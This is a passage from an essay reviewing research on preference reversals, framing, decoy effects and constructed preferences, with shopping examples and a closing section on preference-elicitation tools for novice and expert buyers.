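Economists had good reason to doubt these results, since their theories assume that people choose what they value most. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws that would make the effect irrelevant to economics. One was that the experimenters had been psychologists, which might have made the participants behave oddly.

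Slovic describes experiments in which preference reversals persisted despite attempts to eliminate them. The experimenters offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions and for money won during the experiment, and let people say that they were indifferent. They also tested whether people were quoting high prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions.

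Other economists tried stronger incentives. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the prizes and made one bet in a pair worth more on average than the other, but still found many reversals. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each person and increased the possible losses. He found a somewhat lower reversal rate than Grether and Plott had, but conceded that the effect was persistent.

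These attempts rule out several simple explanations, including that people were careless because the sums were trivial. They don't establish whether the mistake was in the choices, in the prices, or in assuming that the two should match.

### Finding the source of the contradiction

Someone might choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher for either of two reasons. Her preferences might be intransitive, meaning that she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. Or her choices might be consistent with one another but not with her prices, which would violate procedure invariance.

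Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sum of money to the choices. Take the gambler who chose the safer bet, but priced it at 10 chips and the long shot at 20. The researchers could offer her 15 chips as an alternative to each bet in turn:

- If she takes the long shot over 15 chips, and 15 chips over the safer bet, her choices are intransitive.
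- If she takes 15 chips over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she said it was worth 20.
- If she takes the safer bet over 15 chips, she has underpriced the safer bet, because she said it was worth 10.

She can also make both pricing errors at once. The experiment produced reversals at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only about 10% of them were intransitive, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing the long shot, without the other error, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choices and, as Slovic points out, the term does not imply that the choices reveal the true preference and the price is biased.

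A shop that asks only direct comparison questions would usually miss these reversals, because the choices usually fit together. It would find the contradiction only by asking in some other form. If most reversals had been intransitive, the shop could have caught them by asking about enough pairs and looking for cycles, such as a customer preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Why prices favour the bigger prize

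Tversky and colleagues explained the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars is easy to turn into a price in dollars, whereas a chance of 2/12 needs some conversion. A person may therefore start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough. She starts from 79 chips on the long shot and 12 on the safer bet, so adjusting too little inflates the price of the long shot far more.

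If that is right, using non-cash prizes should reduce the reversals. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with three pairs of bets for cash and three for prizes such as dinner for two at a good restaurant or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town. Slovic reports that the reversal rate was 41% for the cash prizes and 24% for the others. Shared units seem to matter a good deal, but the remaining 24% needs another explanation.

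The effect also occurs without gambles. In another experiment, people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and 74% took the earlier payment. When they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% named a higher sum for the later one. More than half reversed their preference, mostly by overpricing the $2,500.

Schkade and Johnson found more direct evidence in 1989 by using a computer to track what people looked at. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when they set prices than when they chose. Among those who did not reverse, the difference was small. The price question apparently changed what people thought about as well as how they expressed their preferences.

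A shop therefore cannot check a direct comparison just by asking what the customer would pay. If one fridge is quieter and the other saves £40 a year in electricity, asking about price will probably draw the customer's attention to the £40.

### Why choices favour the main attribute

Asking people to choose between options can also bias their answers. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people first adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equally good. The options might be two baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs, or two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched. They should have had no reason to favour either, but they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute, such as the player with the higher batting average.

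In the first of these tasks, called matching, the person fills in a missing value to make two options equally good, as the doctor did with her two salaries. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed the prominence effect, in which the more important, or prominent, attribute carries more weight in choice than in matching.

One of their problems concerned two highway safety programmes. Programme X would save more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life saved. When the researchers asked people to choose, 67% chose X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who answered that X would match Y at a cost of $40 million should choose Y if X actually costs $55 million. By that reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X.

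Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that people reason differently in the two tasks. Someone who is choosing can pick the programme that saves more lives without weighing the cost, which is easy to do and to defend to others. Matching requires a number, so the person must decide how much money the extra lives are worth.

The same thing happened when Irwin and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer upgrade, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. According to Slovic, people chose the cleaner air because the reasons for wanting it are nobler, and put a higher price on the computer because they associate computers with prices.

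Suppose durability matters most to the shirt buyer, and she knows the lyocell shirt costs £10 more and lasts a year longer. If the shop asked her what price difference would make the shirts equally good, she would say £8. But when she sees two buttons, she clicks "lyocell" because it lasts longer. The shop concludes that a year of wear is worth at least £10 to her and starts recommending other shirts on that basis. More direct comparisons will not correct this estimate if they are all biased in the same direction.

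Matching may give durability too little weight, so the experiments do not establish that £8 is her real rate and £10 a mistake. But a direct comparison cannot be treated as a neutral measure of how she trades money against durability. The form of the question should matter most when the options are close, since a shirt that cost £60 more would probably lose under either form. It should not matter when one option is better on every attribute.

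### Strategies for choosing

Scale compatibility and prominence each explain a particular pattern. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued more broadly that people have several decision strategies and switch between them depending on the task. The earlier example of the informed boot buyer shows how much the strategy can matter. Boot A, at £80, is cheaper and slightly lighter, while boot B, at £120, fits much better.

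| Strategy | What she does | Boot she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | Multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results | B, by 0.67 to 0.46 |
| Lexicographic | Compares the boots on fit, the attribute that matters most to her | B |
| Counting wins | Counts the attributes on which each boot is better | A, by two to one |
| Elimination | Rejects anything over £100 and takes what is left | A |

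She knows the same facts in every row and would give the same weights if asked. Only the first strategy uses all of that information, but it takes six multiplications and four additions even for two boots and three attributes. The lexicographic strategy takes one comparison once she knows that fit comes first. Payne and his colleagues estimated each strategy's effort by counting small mental steps like these.

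Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne developed the account further in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998). They named four goals that guide how people choose a strategy: to decide accurately, save effort, avoid unpleasant feelings, and be able to justify the decision. A parent buying a child's car seat may refuse to trade safety against price because thinking about it is distressing. An employee who has to explain a purchase to a manager may want a reason that fits into one sentence.

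The task determines which strategy serves those goals best. With two boots to choose from, the buyer might be able to weigh everything. With forty, she will probably reject most of them on price or size before she looks closely at any. If she has only ten seconds, a shortcut may be more accurate than weighted adding, because she would run out of time before she finished the sum. A side-by-side table makes it easy to compare the boots one attribute at a time, while separate pages make it easier to judge each boot as a whole. The other options on display can also change what she picks.

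The form of the question is also part of the task. Someone asked which of two boots she prefers can stop as soon as she has a good reason to prefer one, but she cannot stop there if the question is "how much?" On this account, we would expect the prominence effect if people want to save effort and be able to justify their choices.

Slovic adds further strategies, such as ignoring what the options have in common or bringing in a new attribute to strengthen the case for one of them. With so many strategies and four goals, the account could explain almost any result after the fact. Its best support comes from effects that researchers predicted, such as the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce.

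*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, by Composto, Duncan and colleagues, presents query theory as an explanation of how attention and memory produce framing effects. According to the theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, and the first brings more reasons to mind than the later ones. Someone selling a mug begins with reasons to keep it and someone buying it begins with reasons to keep the money, so the seller names a higher price. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan reported in 2007 that they could shrink or remove this gap by having people consider the reasons in the opposite order. If the theory is right, the same well-informed customer may express different preferences when asked "would you pay £10 more for a shirt that lasts longer?" and "would you give up a year of wear to save £10?"

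### How much of this is noise?

According to all these accounts, the form of the question changes the preference, or at least the weights behind it. The gap between choices and prices could also arise simply because people make more mistakes in one task than in the other.

Suppose every gambler in a group prefers a long shot to a safer bet, but they sometimes make mistakes when answering. They price the safer bet higher 12% of the time, but they choose it 45% of the time because choosing confuses them. The group then looks more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although nobody's preference has changed.

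O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out how large a gap this kind of error could produce. If we assume only that each person's errors are equally likely to fall above or below her true value, which is their weakest assumption, the share who choose the safer option and the share whose prices favour it can differ by up to 50 percentage points. Their strictest qualitative assumptions add that preferences are spread symmetrically around the average and that people's errors do not depend on their preferences. Both shares must then fall on the same side of 50%.

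They applied these limits to 323 earlier experiments on risk, most of which came from a 2026 meta-analysis by Lu. In 72% of them, more people chose the safer option than priced it higher, which is the usual pattern. But only 45% fell outside the strictest limits, and only 20% did so by more than chance could explain. By this test, the other 80% of this evidence for unstable preferences is compatible with stable ones.

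The same limits give a mixed verdict on the three problems described above:

| Problem | Share favouring the option in choice | Share favouring it in prices or matching | Could stable preferences and noise explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, safer bet | About 50% | About 12% | Yes, but under the strictest assumptions the choices must be close to coin tosses |
| Delayed payments, earlier one | 74% | About 25% | Only under the weakest assumption, and only just |
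| Highway safety, programme X | 67% | 4% | No, because the gap is 63 points |

The most famous example of a preference reversal is also the easiest to attribute to noise. The gamblers' choices had almost no connection with the prices they gave for the bets, as would happen if they had picked more or less at random between two equally valuable bets. The highway problem is much harder to attribute to noise, and it is more relevant to trade-offs between unlike things, such as comfort and money.

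Better data also weaken the case for noise as a general explanation. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed two studies in which the same people had made choices and given valuations. They sorted the data into 84 groupings, averaging 815 people each, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groupings. This result depends on the assumption that preferences and errors are both normally distributed.

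The differences between choices and valuations were less regular in direction than earlier researchers had thought. When people compared a guaranteed sum with a two-outcome bet, they tended to be more cautious in their choices. When the bet had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in their valuations. When they compared two bets with two outcomes each, they were not consistently more cautious in either. A shop therefore could not correct its direct comparisons with one standard adjustment.

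Shubatt and Yang offer an explanation that lies between noise and constructed preferences. They reproduced the classic reversals, then made them disappear by changing the unit in which people valued the options. For bets, people stated what chance of winning a prize was as good as the bet, instead of what sum of money was. For delayed payments, asking for a length of time instead of a sum had the same effect.

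On their account, people may have stable preferences but struggle to compare a long shot with a certain sum, so the bias towards the middle of a price list, described earlier, is stronger for the long shot. The safer bet is easier to price because it is more like a certain sum. Scale compatibility also implies that changing the unit should matter, so the disappearance of the reversals does not by itself show which explanation is right. It does show that contradictory answers to two forms of a question are weak evidence that a person has no preference.

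This complicates the two-question test suggested earlier for telling Anna from Ben. If a well-informed customer contradicts herself once, she may just have slipped. The shop would learn more by asking several times in each form, as Lichtenstein did with the student. The student always chose bet B and always bid more for bet A, a pattern that random slips would seldom produce. Lichtenstein was interviewing him because of his reversal, so his case shows only that such a consistent reversal can happen.

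### Does practice reveal a stable preference?

Plott, who had failed to remove the reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people have stable preferences, but their first answers to an unfamiliar question are often impulsive. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, their behaviour comes to reflect what they want. On this view, the Las Vegas gamblers had not had enough practice with that kind of question.

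Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

It is less clear whether the people in those markets discovered a preference they already had. A gambler who keeps losing chips because she chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher can stop the losses by raising her price for the safer bet, lowering her price for the long shot, or choosing the long shot instead. Any of these changes would make her consistent, and so would following a rule she made up on the spot. To show that practice uncovers a preference, researchers would have to find that people reach the same one regardless of factors such as whether the penalties first push them to change their prices or their choices.

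Experience without penalties seems to have a smaller effect. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they made any decisions. Among those who then chose the safer bet, the average selling price was higher for that bet than for the long shot, consistent with their choice. The usual kind of reversal became less common, but it remained more common than the opposite kind, in which people choose the long shot and price the safer bet higher.

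Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis does not justify relying on a direct comparison that someone faces only once. The shirt buyer answers before she has worn either fabric. It may take her two summers to learn that lyocell was the wrong choice, and by then she may blame the washing machine rather than the fabric. She also has no series of trades to make her answers consistent. People buying a first stroller or choosing an operation are in a similar position, with more at stake.

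The hypothesis is more useful as a reason to delay the question. If people find out what they want through practice, an asker should let them practice first. A shop could lend the customer both shirts for a week and then ask which one she wants to keep.

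## Experiments on the options shown and the act of choosing

A customer who borrowed both shirts for a week could also compare them, and might notice things she would have missed with only one. Seeing two options together can change what people want, even when they learn nothing new about either.

### What a comparison teaches

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and looking for a second-hand music dictionary. Some students saw dictionary A, some saw dictionary B, and some saw both. They all said how much they would pay. Hsee showed the average prices in a chart, and the essay site Read the Sequences gives the figures:

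| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |
| Average price when students saw only this one | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when students saw both | $19 | $27 |

The Las Vegas gamblers contradicted themselves when the question changed from a choice to a price. In the dictionary experiment, the question stayed the same, and only the presence of the other dictionary changed. The $4 gap between the dictionaries when each was seen alone could be due to chance, but the reversal as a whole almost certainly isn't.

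Hsee's explanation is that anyone can tell a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. An attribute is hard to evaluate independently if people can't tell how good a value is without something to compare it with. Such an attribute counts for little until people see two options together.

He tested this by changing what people knew. In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One had less distortion and the other held more discs. Hsee told everyone that lower distortion meant better sound. He told half of them, in addition, that most machines had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

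| | 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | 0.01% distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range not given, one machine seen | $212 | $256 |
| Range not given, both seen | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one machine seen | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, both seen | $222 | $186 |

Adding one sentence about the range removed the reversal. Students who were given this sentence preferred the better-sounding machine whether or not they saw the other one. Like Anna, who only needed to hear which fabric lasted longer, they only needed that information.

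A comparison can therefore create some of the understanding it presupposes, but only if the person can see the attributes and knows which values are better. Hsee's students saw the number of entries, while a customer asked "viscose or lyocell?" hears only the names of two fabrics. The father-to-be in Hoeffler and Ariely's example doesn't know whether a stroller should be heavy or light, so comparing two would show him only that one is heavier.

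A comparison also doesn't show whether a difference matters. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from her score on an unfamiliar exam. When students knew only that higher was better, they rated her 5.1 out of 10 with a score of 1,100 and 5.8 with a score of 1,400. When they also knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Comparing her with one other applicant would have shown the students who scored higher, but not whether either score was good.

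People may even care too much about a difference because they can see it. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper comparing two loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and one ugly but with slightly better sound. She can hear the difference in the shop, so she buys the ugly one. At home, with nothing to compare it with, she no longer notices the better sound, but she sees the ugly speaker every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, found that people who compare options side by side can overestimate how much happier the better one would make them. A 2021 replication by Anvari and colleagues reproduced the finding for people imagining that they had sold different numbers of books, but did not reproduce all the other results.

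Researchers have had more success replicating a 1998 study by Hsee. In one of its experiments, people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for 7 ounces in an overfilled cup than for 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but people who saw both would pay more for the 8 ounces. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, describe their replication as mostly successful. A conference summary, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that the 403 participants favoured the smaller option in all three experiments when they saw one at a time, but that the evidence that they favoured the larger one when they saw both was weaker. The evidence that people misjudge options in isolation is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparing options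 corrects the error.

Researchers and sellers can check directly whether people understand the attributes they are comparing. In a study of hiring, Hsee had students set a salary for a job candidate, then rate from 1 to 4 how clear an idea they had of how good the candidate's grades were and how much experience the number of programs written represented. The ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. A shop could just as easily ask customers whether they know if a product's features are good.

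### Judging one attribute by another

People who can't assess one product attribute may use another as a proxy for it. MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007), in *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, call an attribute a crux if it is important but hard to assess, and a sentinel if it is easy to assess and people associate it with a crux. For example, car buyers want a car that will protect them in a crash, but few can assess that, so they ask about airbags.

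MacDonald and colleagues tested the idea with paper towels. Manufacturers had advertised quilted towels as more absorbent, so quilting was a likely sentinel for absorbency. Members of an online panel made ten choices between towels that all cost the same. The researchers varied what they told people about strength, softness and absorbency:

| What people knew about the three cruxes | People | Importance of quilting |
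|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 0.38 |
| Every towel was average | 73 | 0.16 |
| The towels differed, and each had ratings | 74 | 0.09 |

This measure of importance ranges from 0 to 0.5 for an attribute with two levels. In an imaginary market that sold every possible towel, the three figures would mean that quilted towels made up roughly 94%, 79% and 72% of purchases. In the last version, absorbency mattered most.

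The pattern fits the idea well, but the evidence is not conclusive. The researchers tested whether the three groups' preferences differed overall, but left testing the fall in quilting for later. They also disclosed all three cruxes together, so absorbency may not be the only cause of the fall. Recycled paper, which they considered as another possible sentinel, didn't fit the predicted pattern.

If quilting does work this way, a manufacturer that asks "quilted or plain?" will get a firm answer that is really about absorbency. It might then make a quilted towel that soaks up very little, which customers would not buy again. The shirt buyer made a similar mistake when she judged viscose by the sound of its name. Unlike the boot buyer, who had never thought about fit, the towel buyer knows what she wants but has a poor way of recognising it. Asking her why she chose the quilted towel would probably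 reveal this.

### Adding a third option

An extra option can affect the choice between the first two even if nobody takes it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered some people the first two of these bets and others all three:

| Bet | Share choosing it from two | Share choosing it from three |
|---|---|---|
| 73% chance of $12 | 79% | 63% |
| 28% chance of $33 | 21% | 37% |
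| 28% chance of $30 | Not offered | Under 1% |

The third bet is a decoy that is plainly worse than the second. Only one of 199 people chose it, but adding it nearly doubled the share of people who chose the second bet. This is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. The additive model can't explain this, even with random error, because under that model an extra option can't increase an existing bet's share.

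In the compromise effect, people become more likely to choose an option when adding a third option, not inferior to the others, puts it in the middle. Suppose a shop sells a shirt that lasts one year for £15 and another that lasts two years for £25, and half of its customers buy each. The shop then adds a three-year shirt for £35. Some customers buy that one, but among the rest, 60% now choose the two-year shirt. The original shirts haven't changed, but the two-year shirt is now the moderate option instead of the expensive one.

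Customers could have a sensible reason for this. Someone who doesn't know how long shirts last may conclude from the wider range that two years is normal, much as Hsee's students learned from the range of distortion. That explanation works less well for the bets, because people learn nothing about chances or dollars from seeing a 28% chance of $30.

### The dispute over realistic options

Frederick and colleagues reported the bets partly to show how easily the effect disappears. When they drew the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel instead of printing a percentage, the decoy moved the second bet's share from 34% to 35%. In an experiment with televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when people saw numerical ratings of picture quality. When people saw sample pictures instead, its share fell from 53% to 35%. The researchers repeated this with 4,033 web users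 and allowed for random clicking. The effect appeared again with ratings, but the decoy had no effect with pictures.

The researchers ran 38 studies. When people saw only numbers, the attraction effect appeared in four of five tests. When a picture or description accompanied the numbers, it appeared in two of five. It appeared in none of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute for themselves. In one of these, a diluted grape drink seemed to put people off the normal one, whose share fell from 53% to 39%. The researchers also failed to reproduce five published results that had used realistic options. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) examines whether it matters if a pictured attribute varies in amount or in kind. It cites a 2014 paper by Yang and Lynn as another source of doubt about the effect.

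Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that these failures were unsurprising, because an attribute that matters a lot to people can easily outweigh a decoy, and people may not notice that the decoy is inferior. He argued that the effect often occurs in well-designed studies and in real markets, including when price is one of the attributes.

Other researchers have since tried to meet such objections. According to a 2025 manuscript by Rath and colleagues, Trendl and colleagues tested the effect with films in 2021, met all the conditions that Huber and others had called necessary in 2014, and found no effect. Rath and colleagues suggest that such tests may have failed because the decoy was not truly worse than exactly one of the options. This is a reasonable worry about films, since viewers disagree about which films are worse.

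Simonson's defence makes the effect more believable but less important, because a decoy that works only when people have no strong reason to prefer another option will seldom change a choice that matters much to them. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) note that earlier experiments had shown the effect only among people who were nearly indifferent, like Clara with her two shirts. The stakes were usually imaginary too, as Castillo reports that only one of 52 marketing experiments reviewed by Lichters and colleagues used real incentives.

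The effect is real when options are presented as lists of numbers, but doubtful for most other kinds of presentation. An online shop that compares fridges by litres, decibels and kilowatt-hours should therefore worry about it more than a shop where customers can open the fridges.

### How choosing changes the ratings

Making a choice can also change what people say they value. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, ran two experiments, each with 80 undergraduates. The students first imagined that they were looking for work, and rated features such as a short commute or a cubicle from −5 to +5. They also rated the importance of commute, office, salary and holiday from 0 to 8. Only afterwards did they see two job offers from department stores:

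| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | Generous |

In the first experiment, the researchers put one store in a lively area with good restaurants and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which store got the better location. Location largely determined which job the students chose. Splendor attracted 92% of them when it had the good location, and Bonnie's Best attracted 72% when it did. When the students rated the features again, their ratings had shifted in favour of the job they chose and against the one they rejected, even though good restaurants nearby are a reason to take a job and not a reason to care more about having a private office.

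These students might have been justifying a decision they had already made. To test this, the second experiment dropped the difference in location, cut the longer commute to 35 minutes, and introduced a delay. Students read that another company might buy one of the stores and cancel its new jobs, so they should wait before deciding. While they waited they rated the features a second time, and only then said which job they were leaning towards. The takeover fell through, and they made their choice and gave a third set of ratings. The researchers combined the desirability ratings into a score between −1 and 1, with higher scores favouring Splendor:

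| | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chose Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Students who chose Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Most of the change among students who chose Bonnie's Best came before they committed to a choice. Among those who chose Splendor, the changes were too small to rule out chance. The researchers left out four students who changed their minds after the wait. Simon and colleagues call these changes coherence shifts. They think a slight leaning towards a job makes its features look better, which strengthens the leaning, until one job is clearly ahead and the person can choose with confidence. The experiment supports this, but mostly through the students who chose Bonnie's Best.

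The shifts don't seem to last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students choose between the same two stores, then rate the features again a week later, when the desirability ratings had returned to about their starting level. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices, and the ratings of three of the four groups of choosers returned to their starting level within 15 minutes. The ratings of the fourth group, which chose Bonnie's Best, still favoured that store more than they had at the start.

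The importance ratings recovered less fully. Before choosing, students gave an average importance of 5.7 to the respects in which the job they later chose was worse. This average fell to 4.6 when they chose and was still only 4.8 a week later. With 28 students this may mean little, but it weakens the claim that everything went back to normal.

The experiments also have a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge, in that the ratings at the time of choice named the employer, as in "At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle". A student might have disliked cubicles as much as ever but minded this one less because it came with a better salary.

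Even a brief shift in what people value can affect their answers to follow-up questions. Suppose a customer chooses the lyocell shirt and the shop immediately asks how important durability is to her. She may rate it more highly than she would have five minutes earlier, and the shop will mistake her answer for independent evidence that she chose well. This also weakens the test suggested earlier, of explaining the options and then asking the question in two forms. If the two questions are asked back to back, the answers may agree because choosing has temporarily changed what she values. It would be better to ask about importance before the choice, or to wait a while after it.

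### Preferences that last

Hoeffler and Ariely describe a slower change, in which people new to a category develop stable preferences as they gain experience. Simon and colleagues see no conflict with their own results. The students they studied already knew what a long commute and a cubicle were like, whereas a first-time parent comparing strollers is learning about new attributes. Simon and colleagues expect some of that learning to last. They add that people can still struggle with familiar choices, such as picking a stroller for their third child or choosing between the chicken and the salmon at their favourite restaurant.

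Making one choice may also make the next less sensitive to the options shown. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, had some people choose from a set with a decoy and others from a pair without one. Everyone then chose from a set designed to produce the compromise effect. People who had chosen the option favoured by the decoy from the set with the decoy were less likely to choose the middle option than people who had chosen the same option from the pair.

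This result should make an asker cautious about relying on stable preferences, because the people with steadier preferences were those who made their first choice with a decoy among the options. There is more reason to trust the stated preference of Hoeffler and Ariely's experienced parent, who prefers light strollers because she has pushed a heavy one.

### Did the preferences already exist?

Simonson objected in 2008 that such results may show only how hard people find it to judge amounts and trade-offs, and his objection applies to much of this evidence. The dictionary result fits his account well, because Hsee's students presumably wanted a comprehensive dictionary all along and couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries made one. The CD changer result fits it even better, because students who were told a single fact about distortion had the same preference whether they saw one machine or two.

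The job offers are also less of a problem for Simonson than they first appear. The researchers made the two offers similarly attractive, and Simon and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the shifts strengthened preferences students already had, without reversing them. Simonson's complaint that researchers use methods likely to make people construct preferences seems fair both here and for decoys that work mainly on people who hardly mind which option they get.

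Simonson's critics reasonably found the idea of an "inherent" preference unclear. Suppose the shirt buyer tries lyocell for the first time and loves it. Simonson could say that the shirt awakened a dormant preference for lyocell, but she might equally have formed the preference on the spot, out of her liking for soft, cool fabrics. Nothing she could have said about lyocell beforehand would show which explanation is right. The shop could learn more by lending different customers the two fabrics in different orders. If they tended to prefer whichever they wore first, it would be hard to believe that the preference had been there all along.

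Simonson's objection supports the direct comparison question less than it might seem to. If he is right that people have real preferences for quiet fridges and low bills but find it hard to trade one against the other, they will still have trouble when a shop asks "the quiet one or the cheap one?", because answering requires that trade-off. Ben may know for certain that he wants his shirts to last and still be unable to say whether another year is worth £10.

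### Who chooses the examples

The dispute also affects how much responsibility the asker bears. If showing people options helps form what they want, rather than only uncovering it, then whoever selects the options has some power over them, and a bad selection does more than waste their time. The same is true of an AI agent that chooses which two draft plans to show a user.

Hsee advises manufacturers to advertise a product beside its rival if it is better on an attribute that people can't judge without a comparison, but worse on one that is easy to judge. If the strengths are reversed, Hsee recommends advertising the product by itself. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that designers could increase demand by controlling how customers form their preferences. Simon and colleagues speculate that people overvalue a product just after choosing it, which may be why shops try to sell them a warranty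 at that moment, but the researchers didn't test this with real purchases.

None of these methods requires a lie. A shop that earned more on lyocell could truthfully describe at length how long it lasts, show a lyocell shirt next to a flimsy viscose one, and say nothing about how either fabric feels in hot weather. A customer would find that omission harder to notice than a false claim.

The usual reply is that no way of asking is neutral. A bookshop must show its two dictionaries either separately or together, and each arrangement favours a different dictionary. Asking "viscose or lyocell?" without explanation also influences the answer, because people are left to choose by the sound of the words. Simon and colleagues credit two groups of researchers with comparing preferences to the products of architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people construct their preferences rather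 than uncover them. In the subtitle of a 1999 paper, one of those groups, Payne, Bettman and Schkade, called for a "building code" for measuring preferences.

The comparison with architecture is a good one, but it doesn't excuse every kind of influence. Architects can't avoid shaping how people move around a building, but they are still to blame if a fire exit doesn't lead outside. If askers can't avoid influencing preferences, they need some standard for telling a well-formed preference from a badly formed one.

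Hsee and colleagues propose that whether to compare options should depend on the person's goal. In their view, someone who wants the most valuable option should compare the alternatives, while someone who wants the option she will most enjoy should consider each one separately, if that is how she will use it. In support of comparing, they cite a study in which Frisch and Jones asked people about one past decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The biggest difference was that people more often recalled considering alternatives before the decision that turned out well. This is weak evidence, since people may remember a decision as careless because it went wrong.

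Simon and colleagues suggested in 2004 using formal decision analysis as a benchmark, with a person writing down what matters to her before she sees the options and then checking how far her views had moved by the time she chose. MacDonald and colleagues raise the possibility of designing products that people will like however they form their preferences. An asker could adapt this idea to test the preference itself, by checking whether the customer would choose the same shirt when shown different alternatives, when shown other attributes, and when asked again next week.

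Such a test is worth the trouble for an operation but not for a shirt, and it isn't enough by itself. The boot buyer who had never heard of fit would choose the same boot next week, and might keep choosing it however many alternatives were offered. A choice therefore has to meet a standard of information before a standard of stability, and the asker usually controls the information. It would also help if askers disclosed their own interests. A customer who knows that the shop earns twice as much on lyocell can judge for herself why it talks so much about durability.

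## Shopping and design tools tested with novices and experts

A shop can teach its customers about fabrics before asking which one they want, or it can ask about something they already know, such as how hot their office is, and choose the fabric for them. Designers of shopping tools have tried both approaches, and a few have tested whether the better one depends on how much the customer knows.

### Asking about parts or about needs

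A website that sells custom-built computers usually asks the buyer to choose a processor, memory and disk. Randall, Terwiesch and Ulrich, in *User Design of Customized Products*, call this a parameter-based system because buyers set the design details directly. In a needs-based system, buyers say how much they care about needs such as playing games or working on trains, and software selects the parts.

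Randall and colleagues compared the two approaches for personal computers. People who knew more about computers got better results from the parameter-based system than people who knew less, while novices did better with the needs-based system. Expertise therefore affected how well a method worked, but the first finding compares experts with novices, so it doesn't by itself show that experts should avoid the needs-based system.

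"Do you want 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory?" is a direct comparison question, and a novice doesn't know what the extra memory would do for her. In the needs-based system, the manufacturer has to build that knowledge into the software, including the fact that editing video takes a lot of memory. The system still relies on importance ratings, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2009), in *Understanding the effect of adaptive preference elicitation methods*, found a similar split with recommenders, programs that suggest products. People who knew the subject were more satisfied when they could set a weight for each attribute, while novices preferred to give their opinion of examples. In 2010 the same researchers compared attribute-based questions with needs-based ones, and again the better method depended on the user's knowledge. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi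 (2020) likewise remark in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* that designers mostly keep questions about attribute weights for expert systems because other people find them hard.

However, satisfaction is a weaker measure for novices than for experts. A novice who can't tell a good computer from a bad one may be satisfied with a bad recommendation until she uses the computer for a demanding task, such as editing video.

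### Learning from objections

Needs-based questions work only if someone has identified in advance which needs matter. In example critiquing, the tool instead shows a few real options and lets the person object to them. It adds each objection to a model of what she wants and uses the model to choose new options to show her. She continues until she sees one she wants.

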